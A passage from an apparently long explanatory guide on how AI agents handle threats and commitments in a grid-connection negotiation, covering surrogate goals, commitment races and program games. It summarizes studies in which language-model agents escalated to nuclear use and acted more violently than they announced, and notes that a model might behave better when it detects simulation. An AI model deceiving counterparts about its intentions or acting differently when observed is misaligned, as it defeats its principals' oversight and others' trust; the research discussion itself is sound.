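The policy fails when an opponent threatens anyway. B may not have heard of the policy or may not believe it. B's agent may have already committed itself, or may act out of spite or by mistake. B might even want to punish those who adopt the policy. Baumann warns that a commitment never to give in makes threats less profitable, which gives threateners a reason to punish adopters and so discourage others. He does not regard this as decisive and thinks such commitments might still turn out to be valuable.

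An agent could instead decide each case by comparing the threatened harm with the payment demanded. If a blocked road would harm A by 800, the agent refuses to pay 1,000 to prevent it. If B then finds a way to harm A by 5,000 at the same cost to itself, the agent concedes. That is sensible in the single case, but B can make the threat again next month, and so can anyone else with the same means. Opponents will learn to threaten harm greater than the payment they demand.

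The agent could also concede occasionally, but too rarely for B to gain from threats on average. With a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, it might concede 8 per cent of the time. B's expected gain from a threat would then be 0.08 × 1,000 − 0.92 × 100 = −12. The table gives A's expected loss under each policy when the threatened harm is 5,000.

| A's policy | Opponent threatens only if it pays | Opponent threatens anyway |
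|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 5,000 |
| Weigh each case | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Concede 8% of the time | 0 | 4,680 |

Occasional concessions save A little against a determined opponent, and A needs to know B's costs to set the rate. If the threat cost B only 50 to carry out, B would expect to gain 34 from an agent that concedes 8 per cent of the time. The policy is more useful against small demands. If B demands 50 and carrying out the threat would cost it 100, B profits on average only if A's agent concedes more than two-thirds of the time, so the agent could safely concede half the time. Ordinary software should draw the random number, because a language model can't reliably concede at exactly the chosen rate.

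Whether an agent should always refuse threats or weigh each case depends on the share of opponents, q, who would threaten it even if it always refused. Suppose every opponent is able to make a threat that would do 5,000 in harm. An agent that always refuses loses 5,000q on average, while one that weighs each case gives in and loses 1,000 every time. Always refusing is better if q is below 20%. If the harm were 100,000, it would be better only if q were below 1%. Always refusing is therefore hardest to justify when the threatened harm is greatest, and no principal should want it when lives are at stake.

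A's best policy is probably to have its agent refuse ordinary threats and let a person handle any threat of very large harm. The agent can then truthfully say that it has no authority to concede. B may still aim its threats at that person, so A should keep secret how severe a threat must be before the agent refers it, and decide beforehand how the person will respond. The agent should also record every threat and report it to the grid operator, which makes threats less attractive.

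### How language models threaten and respond

Much of the evidence on AI systems making threats comes from simulated international crises. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight AI agents ran fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The study tested five models, and all eight agents in a simulation used the same one. Each day, every agent could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios, which began after an invasion, after a cyberattack, or without any conflict.

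All five models escalated at first, even in the neutral scenario, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training. The agents also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that different prompts could have made the agents more or less aggressive.

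*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and let each side act differently from what it announced. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

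At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
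| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These threats rarely worked. The other side reduced its aggression after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. If a threatener in the grid example succeeded only one time in four, it would come out ahead on average only if the prize were worth more than three times what it would lose by carrying out the threat.

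Announcements were also a poor guide to behaviour. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more violent moves went further than it had said. GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without one, and won six of eight with one. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack near the end, just after Gemini had cited its record of not acting on its announcements. An agent that has seen an opponent bluff several times should not assume that the opponent will still be bluffing as the deadline approaches.

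These models may escalate less readily elsewhere than they did in Payne's games. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. Escalating therefore gained territory even when the other side did not back down, and conceding lost it almost automatically. The description of one of the two leaders also stressed unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios the players were told that their opportunity might not come again. A model that escalates under these instructions may be playing its assigned role well.

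Two of the three full nuclear wars in Payne's study happened by accident. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more violent one, and never replaced it with a milder one. GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme in both accidental wars, while Gemini chose full war in the third. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the study as more carefully caveated than most of the headlines about it.

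Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain all of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. No people played the same game for comparison, although Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The rates of nuclear use are therefore weak evidence about real crises. The effect of deadlines is more useful to a principal because it is easy to test. If the operator's offer to A and B expires on Friday, A should simulate the last hours of the talks as well as the first.

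In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, models responded to threats in different ways. Some seemed inclined never to give in. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real threats. The researchers suggest that pointless threats are rare in training data, so a model may assume that anyone who makes a threat knows it will hurt. They had to rewrite their prompts to get more varied and sensible behaviour. An agent that gives in to pointless threats would also encourage opponents who have no real means of harming its principal.

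### Giving threats a harmless target

Every refusal policy leaves A exposed to harm from an opponent that carries out its threat. A *surrogate goal* is meant to remove that harm. The principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal does not care about, and the agent responds to threats against this goal as it would to threats against something the principal does care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it a year later.

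In Baumann's example, Alice fears that someone will demand money and threaten to kill her. She comes to care as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as she does about staying alive. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she is still alive. People can't easily change their goals like this, but a developer might be able to give an AI agent such a goal from the start.

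For the grid connection, A could tell its agent to care as much about B burning $100,000 of its own money as about B blocking the road. Both acts cost B 100 in thousands of dollars. Suppose the agent concedes to either threat with probability 0.3. Conceding costs A 1,000 and a blocked road only 800, so a perfect calculator would refuse, but the agent may sometimes misjudge the harm. The expected results are:

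- B gains 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 100 = 230 from either threat.
- A loses 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 800 = 860 if B threatens to block the road.
- A loses 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 if B threatens to burn money.

The surrogate goal reduces A's expected loss by 560 without reducing B's expected gain of 230. A policy of refusing everything would eliminate that gain, so B has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than to resist that policy. The surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which a later section covers in general. But it doesn't stop extortion, since A still expects to lose 300 through concessions.

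The agent must take both threats equally seriously. If it conceded to the money-burning threat only 20 per cent of the time, B would expect to gain 120 from that threat and would go back to threatening the road. If it conceded 40 per cent of the time, B would readily threaten to burn money, but A's expected loss would rise to 400 and more opponents would find it worthwhile to threaten A.

Even when the two threats are equally effective, B has no reason to prefer the harmless one. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes surrogate threats that cost the threatener slightly less to carry out. If B had to burn only 90, it would expect 237 instead of 230. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent less willing to concede to the original threat. The disadvantage is that this also changes how the agent treats an opponent that has never noticed the surrogate goal.

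B must also believe that the agent has the goal. This is hard, because once B threatens to burn money, A would like its agent to refuse, since refusing wouldn't hurt A. If B suspects that A will overrule the agent, or that the agent is only pretending to care, B will threaten the road instead. A is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, as long as the agent responds to threats against the road as it did before.

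Baumann expects advanced AI systems to have better ways of proving their goals than people do, for example by letting a threatener run a faithful simulation of them. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of the goal can threaten it. Announcing the goal is therefore easier before the agent adopts it. The agent also needs a reason to keep the goal. Otherwise, it might delete the goal or add another surrogate to protect it.

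If a surrogate goal doesn't affect an agent's ordinary work, others may doubt that the agent has it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers often infer what an agent values from what it does. If A's agent never spends anything to stop people burning money, B may conclude that it doesn't care whether they do. The agent could show that it cares by spending A's money on prevention, but that would be wasteful. Baumann would prefer to build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly.

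### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat.

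The agent could only give in or refuse. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in to the original threat before any change. They then measured how closely its responses to the surrogate threat matched that rate under four methods:

- **Prompting** explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further, on examples that paired surrogate threats with suitable responses.
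- **Three-step scaffolding** used ordinary code to call the model up to three times. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the original one, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation** followed the same steps but used a model trained specifically for the rewriting.

The scaffolding keeps each step in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the final decision has no information that the threat was harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model with this information would be less likely to give in. A is tempted to overrule its agent for the same reason.

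Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, and three-step scaffolding was a close second. Prompting did much worse across all the models. It also changed how models responded to the original threats, while the other methods left those responses almost unchanged. GPT-3.5 did better when fine-tuned on examples it wrote itself than on examples written by the stronger GPT-4.

They also tested for side effects. This surrogate goal should not change how an agent behaves when nobody is making a threat, for example by leading it to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it. Three-step scaffolding changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points, prompting with step-by-step reasoning by a little over 5, and fine-tuning by about 9. Prompting without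 step-by-step reasoning changed it by more than 10 points, which the researchers imagine would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

Prompting also sometimes harmed unrelated abilities. Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, did much worse on standard benchmarks, apparently because it refused more questions. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favour three-step scaffolding overall because it had the fewest side effects.

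With scaffolding, GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers. A model may treat writing out a threat as helping with extortion. A principal that uses this method should therefore decide what happens when the rewriting fails. If the agent ignores the surrogate threat, B will learn to threaten the road.

The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models should be better at recognising and rewriting threats, but they may also be better at working out that a surrogate threat is harmless. The experiment did not include a threatener that could choose between the two threats, so it does not show that a threatener would switch to the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. That would be a stronger test, especially if the threatener had to decide whether to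 believe in the surrogate goal.

### Where surrogate goals may fail

B may keep threatening to block the road for reasons A can't see. If A's delay would bring B new customers worth 60, blocking the road costs B only 40, and B expects 272 from that threat instead of 230. To make the threat to burn money more attractive to B, A's agent would have to concede to it about 34 per cent of the time. A's expected loss would rise from 300 to about 340, still far below 860. But A doesn't know about the 60, so it has to guess how much extra to concede. Baumann describes this as a trade-off between deflecting threats and keeping a strong bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models the case in which the threatener's costs are private.

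B could also threaten to both block the road and burn money. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that a threatener can raise the stakes harmlessly. For example, Alice could care about how large the sphere is, and A's agent about how much money B burns. This makes a double threat less useful but does not rule it out.

A surrogate goal can also attract new threats. Only B can block A's road, but anyone with $100,000 can threaten to burn the money. If A's agent cared about all such threats, strangers with no power over A could demand concessions. The agent should respond only when the threatener could have made an equivalent threat against something A actually values, and ignore other threats to burn money. The experiment's scenarios stated what the threatener could do and roughly what it would cost. A real agent would have to learn this from an opponent that has reason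 to exaggerate.

The comparison is harder when a threat affects other people. Blocking the road would also delay A's building contractor, who might press A to give in. The contractor doesn't care whether B burns money, so the two threats put different pressure on A. Oesterheld and colleagues raise this problem for threats that involve a third agent, but leave it for future work. A later section covers bystanders who suffer when someone carries out a threat.

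Several targets may also want to protect the same thing. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives, who don't want her to die either, each adopt a different surrogate goal. An extortionist may then prefer to threaten Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate goal affects only one person. The family could choose a common surrogate goal, but a member might do better by choosing a rarer one that attracts fewer threats. A grid operator could avoid some of these problems by setting one standard surrogate goal for all the agents on its network, though each agent would still have to trust that the others had adopted it.

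Some threats have no clear harmless equivalent. If B threatens to publish A's confidential plans, B loses almost nothing by doing so, and must therefore lose almost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat. This makes the surrogate threat hard to distinguish from idle talk. The target may also have more choices than giving in or refusing. A firm facing a negative advertising campaign can respond with positive advertisements, but it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be.

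The baseline problem also arises here. Suppose B says it will sue A unless A pays for damage to the road. If B has a good claim, the lawsuit is a legitimate remedy, and B has no reason to accept a bonfire instead. If the claim is baseless and B only wants to drain A's funds, the lawsuit is a threat. A's agent cannot tell which is true by rewording B's message, so it should pass such cases to a lawyer.

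## Making commitments without racing to commit first

B's threat to block the road is easier to believe if B can no longer change its mind. B could tell its agent to block the road after any refusal, then give up the power to alter those instructions. This would be a *commitment*, a binding restriction on one's own later choices that the other side can verify. A firm can commit to a demand for megawatts in the same way. The side that commits first often gains, so both sides have a reason to hurry, and they may commit to demands that can't both be met.

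### Why locking in a demand can pay

Suppose each agent can hand the talks to a successor that will accept no less than 60 MW. If A's agent does this and B's agent learns of it before doing the same, B can have 40 MW or nothing, so it takes 40. If neither agent does it, they split the connection 50/50. If both do it before either finds out, their claims add up to 120 MW and neither firm gets a connection.

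This is the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of two AI systems that each demand 60 per cent, applied to the grid. Let r be the probability that the other agent locks in 60 MW without having seen what the first agent did. The first agent's expected share in MW is then:

- from locking in, 60(1 − r);
- from waiting, 50(1 − r) + 40r = 50 − 10r.

Locking in is better whenever r is below 20 per cent. If both agents estimate r at 10 per cent, each expects 54 MW from locking in and 49 MW from waiting, so both lock in and get nothing.

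Accurate beliefs reduce the damage but do not remove it. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent commits 20 per cent of the time, and they clash in 4 per cent of cases. Each firm then expects 48 MW, 2 MW less than if neither agent could commit.

Locking in a commitment helps only if the other side sees it and adjusts to it. A secret commitment therefore has no benefit, but it carries the same risk of a clash.

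The risk of clashing commitments grows with the time needed to verify them. Suppose each agent needs five hours to check what the other has committed to. When A's agent commits, it does not know what B's agent did in the previous five hours, and B's agent will not learn of A's commitment for another five. The commitments clash if B's agent commits at any point in that ten-hour window. If B's agent is equally likely to commit at any time over 100 hours, the risk is about 10 per cent. With a one-hour check, it would be about 2 per cent.

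Faster checks make each attempt to lock in safer, but they also encourage more attempts and reward whichever agent is quicker. With a 15-hour check, the risk would be about 30 per cent and a well-informed agent would rather wait. If a faster check cuts the risk to 2 per cent, locking in looks worthwhile.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in once someone has credibly committed to a threat. At that point giving in has better consequences than resisting, even if the threatener created the situation on purpose.

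In everyday life, reputation restrains both tendencies. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if that will invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, or few others are watching, the immediate loss outweighs any effect on reputation. The agent that commits first can then largely dictate what the others do. In Chicken, a driver can do this by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver can still swerve.

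Here, an agent commits "first" if it commits before learning of the others' commitments, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the others while making its own choices, and it yields to any commitments it knows of when it chooses. An agent that thinks hard about its rival may work out that the rival will be stubborn, which gives it a reason to give way. It can avoid this by committing before it has thought the matter through. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing sooner.

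Early commitments are likely to be poor ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to resisting and heavily punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

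One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code and could prove the commitment to others more easily than a person can. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against. And people do make brutal threats when no authority can stop them.

The point about code is the strongest of these, because people can usually abandon their commitments. But code would also let AI systems make subtler commitments than people can, including ones that adapt to what the other side has done. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he argues that the stakes justify giving them much more thought.

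### Why a promise to back down may be exploited

The obvious remedy is a demand with an escape clause. A's agent could demand 60 MW but accept 40 if it finds that B's agent has also locked in 60. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that A's agent might reject this clause because B's agent, if it can read the clause, can lock in 60 MW at no risk and always leave A with 40. A rigid demand would have won A 60 MW if B's agent were still free to adjust.

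The escape clause may still be worth including. A rigid demand brings A 60(1 − r) on average, where r is the chance, by A's estimate, that B has already locked in. If r exceeds one-third, that is less than the 40 A gets with an escape clause that B fully exploits.

B could try to avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) shows how this can backfire. Suppose A has registered its program on a server that both sides trust, and the program can detect whether B's agent has looked at it. An agent that looks probably means to adapt its claim, so A has a reason to demand more from it. If A's program demands 60 MW from an agent that looked, B gets the remaining 40 MW by looking. If B instead claims 50 MW without looking, it gets 50 MW when A's program is compatible with that claim and nothing otherwise. B can therefore expect to get more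 by not looking if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the claims will be compatible.

Perhaps each agent could treat the other's choice as bound to match its own, as in the earlier case of two copies playing Chicken. Neither would then demand 60. DiGiovanni replies that, besides sharing a theory of rational choice, the agents would need to model the problem alike, notice the same evidence and take the same shortcuts in their calculations. He claims only that none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or that it is rational to risk it.

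### Bargaining before and after commitments are fixed

DiGiovanni's model, published in June 2026, divides bargaining into two phases at T, the moment when both agents first know which single program each has committed to. A *program* is a complete procedure for the talks, including what to demand and what to do if they fail. It can respond to information about the other side's program. One of his example programs demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the other side disagrees.

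After T, the programs run and either reach compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones. If the demands are incompatible, each side does what its program prescribes for failed talks. The sides therefore make most of their strategic choices before T.

In that earlier phase, an agent can commit to a single program or only narrow down its options. For example, A's agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice, or its developer might write a strong norm of impartial bargaining into a document that B can audit. Both steps narrow the options without fixing a number of megawatts. An agent can also use the time to think, or to develop better ways to make and verify commitments.

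The agent can also control what it learns. Suppose A's agent wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that it will. Meanwhile, B's agent might lock in a high demand, expecting A's agent to see this and give way. B's agent has less reason to lock in that demand if it can see that A's agent has stopped receiving information about B's commitments. But B's agent may stop receiving information about A's commitments for the same reason, and then both must choose without knowing what the other has committed to.

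This is partly why DiGiovanni does not assume that AI bargainers will reach a Nash equilibrium. Many programs are possible, so the agents start out uncertain about each other. A rival's program may demand more from an agent that has learned enough to predict it, so an agent may not want to reduce this uncertainty as a player would in most games.

Some formal results, including one by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer from 1993, show rational players learning to play an equilibrium through repeated experience. DiGiovanni doubts that this experience would be a good guide. B's behaviour when it traded 2 MW for an evening reveals little about what it will lock in when its whole connection is at stake. B will also have revised its beliefs about other agents since then.

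Another argument for equilibrium is that rational agents can predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that there are several clusters of rational agents, each predictable only by its own members. Copies of one language model might form such a cluster, but similarity may not be enough even for them. In the shared-resource experiment described earlier, pairs of the same model did worse than mixed pairs when their goals conflicted most.

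He recommends asking what each agent could plausibly believe about the other and which commitment would then look best to it. The 20 per cent threshold for locking in 60 MW comes from a simple calculation of this kind. The calculation shows which beliefs would lead to a clash, but not how likely AI systems are to hold them.

The model leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. It therefore fits a single high-stakes negotiation better than dealings between two firms that will share a substation for decades. B might hesitate to lock in 60 MW if it needs A's cooperation every winter. The model also leaves out private information, commitments that are only partly credible, and the choices of human developers.

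### The case that capable agents would not race

The race to commit first depends on each side giving way once it sees that the other has committed. If an agent won't give way for that reason, the other side gains nothing by committing first.

Suppose A's agent considers 50 MW each fair, and B's agent has locked in a demand for 60. A's agent can accept the remaining 40 MW with a probability slightly below 50/60, or about 83 per cent. B then expects slightly less than 50 MW, so locking in gains it nothing. This is the method described earlier for threats, in which the target concedes too rarely for threats to be worthwhile. The method works however early B commits, as long as B expects A to use it, so A does not need to commit first.

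The method also helps when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. If A asks for 57.1 MW under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B's agent thinks 50 is fair, B's agent can accept with probability 50/57.1. The deal then fails about one time in eight, rather than every time, as it would if both sides refused to move.

A should judge this policy as a whole, before it knows what B will do. Once B has locked in its demand, refusing seems irrational, because A expects only about 33 MW from the policy when it could take 40. A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging illustrates the benefit of judging a policy in advance. Someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Paying gains you nothing once you have seen heads, but before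 the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average.

An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best beforehand, even when it later learns something that makes the policy unprofitable, so it acts as though it had committed from the start. A discussion on Schmied's blog describes much the same idea as imagining the commitments one would most want from behind a veil of ignorance, then sticking to them. Rivals who understand how an updateless agent behaves have no reason to lock in a demand that it will often refuse.

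*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), also disputes the time pressure. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it settles its own commitment before looking at the other side's. The post also proposes commitments that fail gradually when they clash.

In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys anything above 49 per cent that the other takes, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each agent's final share x must then satisfy

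x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so x = 47.

The demands overlapped by 2 points, and the agents lost 6 points between them rather than everything. Under the same rule, two demands for 60 per cent would leave each agent with 20. Overreaching would also be unattractive, since an agent that demanded 70 against the other's 51 would get 28 and leave the other with 9.

The post's author soon became less confident, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately and be influenced before committing. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception and yield to any rival that had locked in its ultimatum before the rival could know about the exception. This would prevent clashes with such rivals without encouraging anyone to become one. But if many agents reasoned this way,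 locking in an ultimatum early and in ignorance would benefit an agent after all.

A commenter on the post offered another reason for optimism, which is that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if the agent now bound by it can no longer back down. The author thought this might better explain why races would end fairly, but was no longer certain that they would. The author still defended gradual penalties as a way to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

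### What the disagreement turns on

An updateless policy is only as good as the beliefs it is based on. An agent that initially expects most others to give way may decide, from those beliefs alone, to demand 60 MW and never retreat. If it meets another agent with the same expectations, each follows the policy it judged best and neither gets anything. B could also copy the refusal method but use a different standard of fairness, insisting that 60 MW is its fair share and rejecting A's demand for 50 MW often enough to make that demand unprofitable.

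It is unclear whether greater intelligence would solve the problem of commitment races. A stronger Go program plays better against a fixed opponent but gains no advantage over an equally strong copy of itself. In bargaining, more capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to gain at each other's expense, and nobody knows which ability would grow faster. Agents may also have little relevant practice, since high-stakes commitment races are rare and an agent that locks in a bad policy may not get a second attempt.

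The disagreement between the two camps therefore comes down to whether capable agents will share enough of their expectations and standards of fairness before they commit. If they do, everyone expects aggressive demands to fail, so nobody makes them. But if each agent has its own expectations and a reason not to check them against the other's, even intelligent agents can clash.

The premise is most plausible for agents that have had a long time to reason and can refer to a public standard, and least plausible for early systems from competing developers, especially if the people in charge are in a hurry. A principal today should not rely on its agent's intelligence to prevent a clash.

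### Programs that read each other

A *conditional commitment* binds an agent to different actions depending on what the other side has committed to. Moshe Tennenholtz gave an influential account of such commitments in 2004. In his *program games*, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

Suppose both data centres are running and each firm can limit its use of power at peak hours. If both do, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one does, it gains 0 and the other gains 5. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm does better by not limiting its use, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3.

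Now suppose each firm submits this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, limit use. Otherwise, don't." The two programs match, so both limit use and both firms get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program doesn't limit A's use, and B gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if the firms meet only once, and neither has to trust a promise or go first.

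The weakness is that the programs must be identical. An extra space or a renamed variable stops them from cooperating, and two firms that write their software separately will never produce the same text. A grid operator could publish a standard program for both to use, but then any repair to one copy would end cooperation until the other copy had the same repair.

One solution is a program that cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Mihály Bárász and colleagues analysed such a program, called FairBot, in 2014. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound.

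It may seem that two FairBots would each wait for the other. They cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which applies to a statement S as follows:

1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true.
3. The proof system can itself establish step 2, that S is true if it is provable.
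4. Löb's theorem states that a system which can prove this about S can also prove S.
5. Both FairBots therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

FairBot can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself. The original argument put no limit on the length of the search, but Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limited computing power, provided the limit is high enough.

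Another solution is simulation, as in the disclosure program described earlier. Caspar Oesterheld's version cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, and each earlier run then copies that cooperation. If e is 1 per cent, this takes 100 program runs on average. A program that never cooperates would average 5e + (1 − e) = 1.04 against this one, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

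These methods are hard to apply to language models. Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in an open-ended negotiation. Simulating one is easier, but A would have to give B a working copy of the network and all the information the agent has. A model that detects the simulation might also behave better there than in the real negotiation.

It is more practical to put the commitment in ordinary software around the model. DiGiovanni lists a similar idea, in which separate code handles an agent's basic demands and the conditions for renegotiating them. A's software might sign a peak-hours agreement only if B's software contains the matching clause. B can read A's code without understanding A's model, but it still has to verify that A is running that code and that A's agent cannot sign any other way.

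### Many possible agreements

Program games can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for these games. Roughly, programs can sustain in equilibrium any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. In the peak-hours game, that minimum is 1. Suppose a random signal that both programs can see tells both firms to limit their use half the time, and only B to do so the other half. A gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B's program can accept this in equilibrium because A's program would leave B with 1 if B's program refused.

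For the grid connection, the theorem rules out almost no outcomes. Either firm can block the deal and leave the other with zero, so any division of the 100 MW can be an equilibrium, including wasteful ones such as 30–70. If A's program accepts only 60–40 and B's accepts only 50–50, they fail to agree even if each can read the other perfectly.

Programs that read each other can remove the fear of cheating, but they don't settle the dispute over shares. The firms can also still race to commit first when they choose their programs. In Tennenholtz's game, both players submit their programs at the same time. But if B can fix its program first and show it to A, B can choose the division it likes best and leave A to accept it or get nothing.

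Transparency can still limit the damage. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe programs that guarantee each side a deal at least as good as the worst one it might have agreed to. They argue that if agents are transparent enough, each would plausibly have a reason to use such programs. The next section covers this approach under the name "renegotiation".

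### What to leave uncommitted

Committing to a fixed number of megawatts is the most dangerous option for A and B. They can more safely commit to a procedure, such as using capacity figures that an engineer has certified, or never threatening what the other firm already has. Such commitments rarely conflict with each other. Committing to a division rule is riskier, because the other firm may have chosen a different one. It is safer if both rules come from the short published list recommended earlier and each firm remains free to accept the other's rule.

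Any commitment should also have an end date. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems go to war over policies they adopted years before they met. If A's commitment lapses when the current talks end, it can't cause a clash with a future neighbour A knows nothing about.

Some commitments that look cautious can still rule out good options. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception that lets the system adopt one when it cannot consult anyone. The case is extreme, and the exception needs care because an AI system might misuse any permission to change its values. In a less extreme case, A might forbid its agent to consider any new bargaining procedure after talks begin. That rule would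 protect the agent from tricks, but it would also prevent A from accepting a new procedure that is better for both firms.

The agent should not be able to make irrevocable commitments. A can reserve that power for the software that checks its deals, and prevent the agent from delegating to a successor. A may then lose a race to commit. In the example above, that would leave A with 10 MW less than an even split, while a clash would leave it with 50 MW less. B may try to exploit A's restraint by locking in 60 MW. A's agent could then refuse one time in six, but refusing would put the whole project at risk, so A might reasonably prefer to take the 40 MW. A rule that binds both firms would protect A better than its own willingness to refuse.

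### Shortening the delay and removing the prize

The firms can speed up verification by agreeing before the talks on a standard form for commitments, a place to register them and a person or program to check them. Confirming that a short piece of published code is running takes much less time than inspecting an unfamiliar AI system.

Faster checks also make it more tempting to lock in first, so the firms should combine them with a waiting period. If checking takes an hour, a registered demand could take effect only after a day. If the other firm registers an incompatible demand during that day, both demands would lapse and the talks would resume. B could therefore cancel A's demand for 60 MW by registering an incompatible one. This removes the advantage of being first and ensures that neither firm loses the connection because it didn't know what the other had done.

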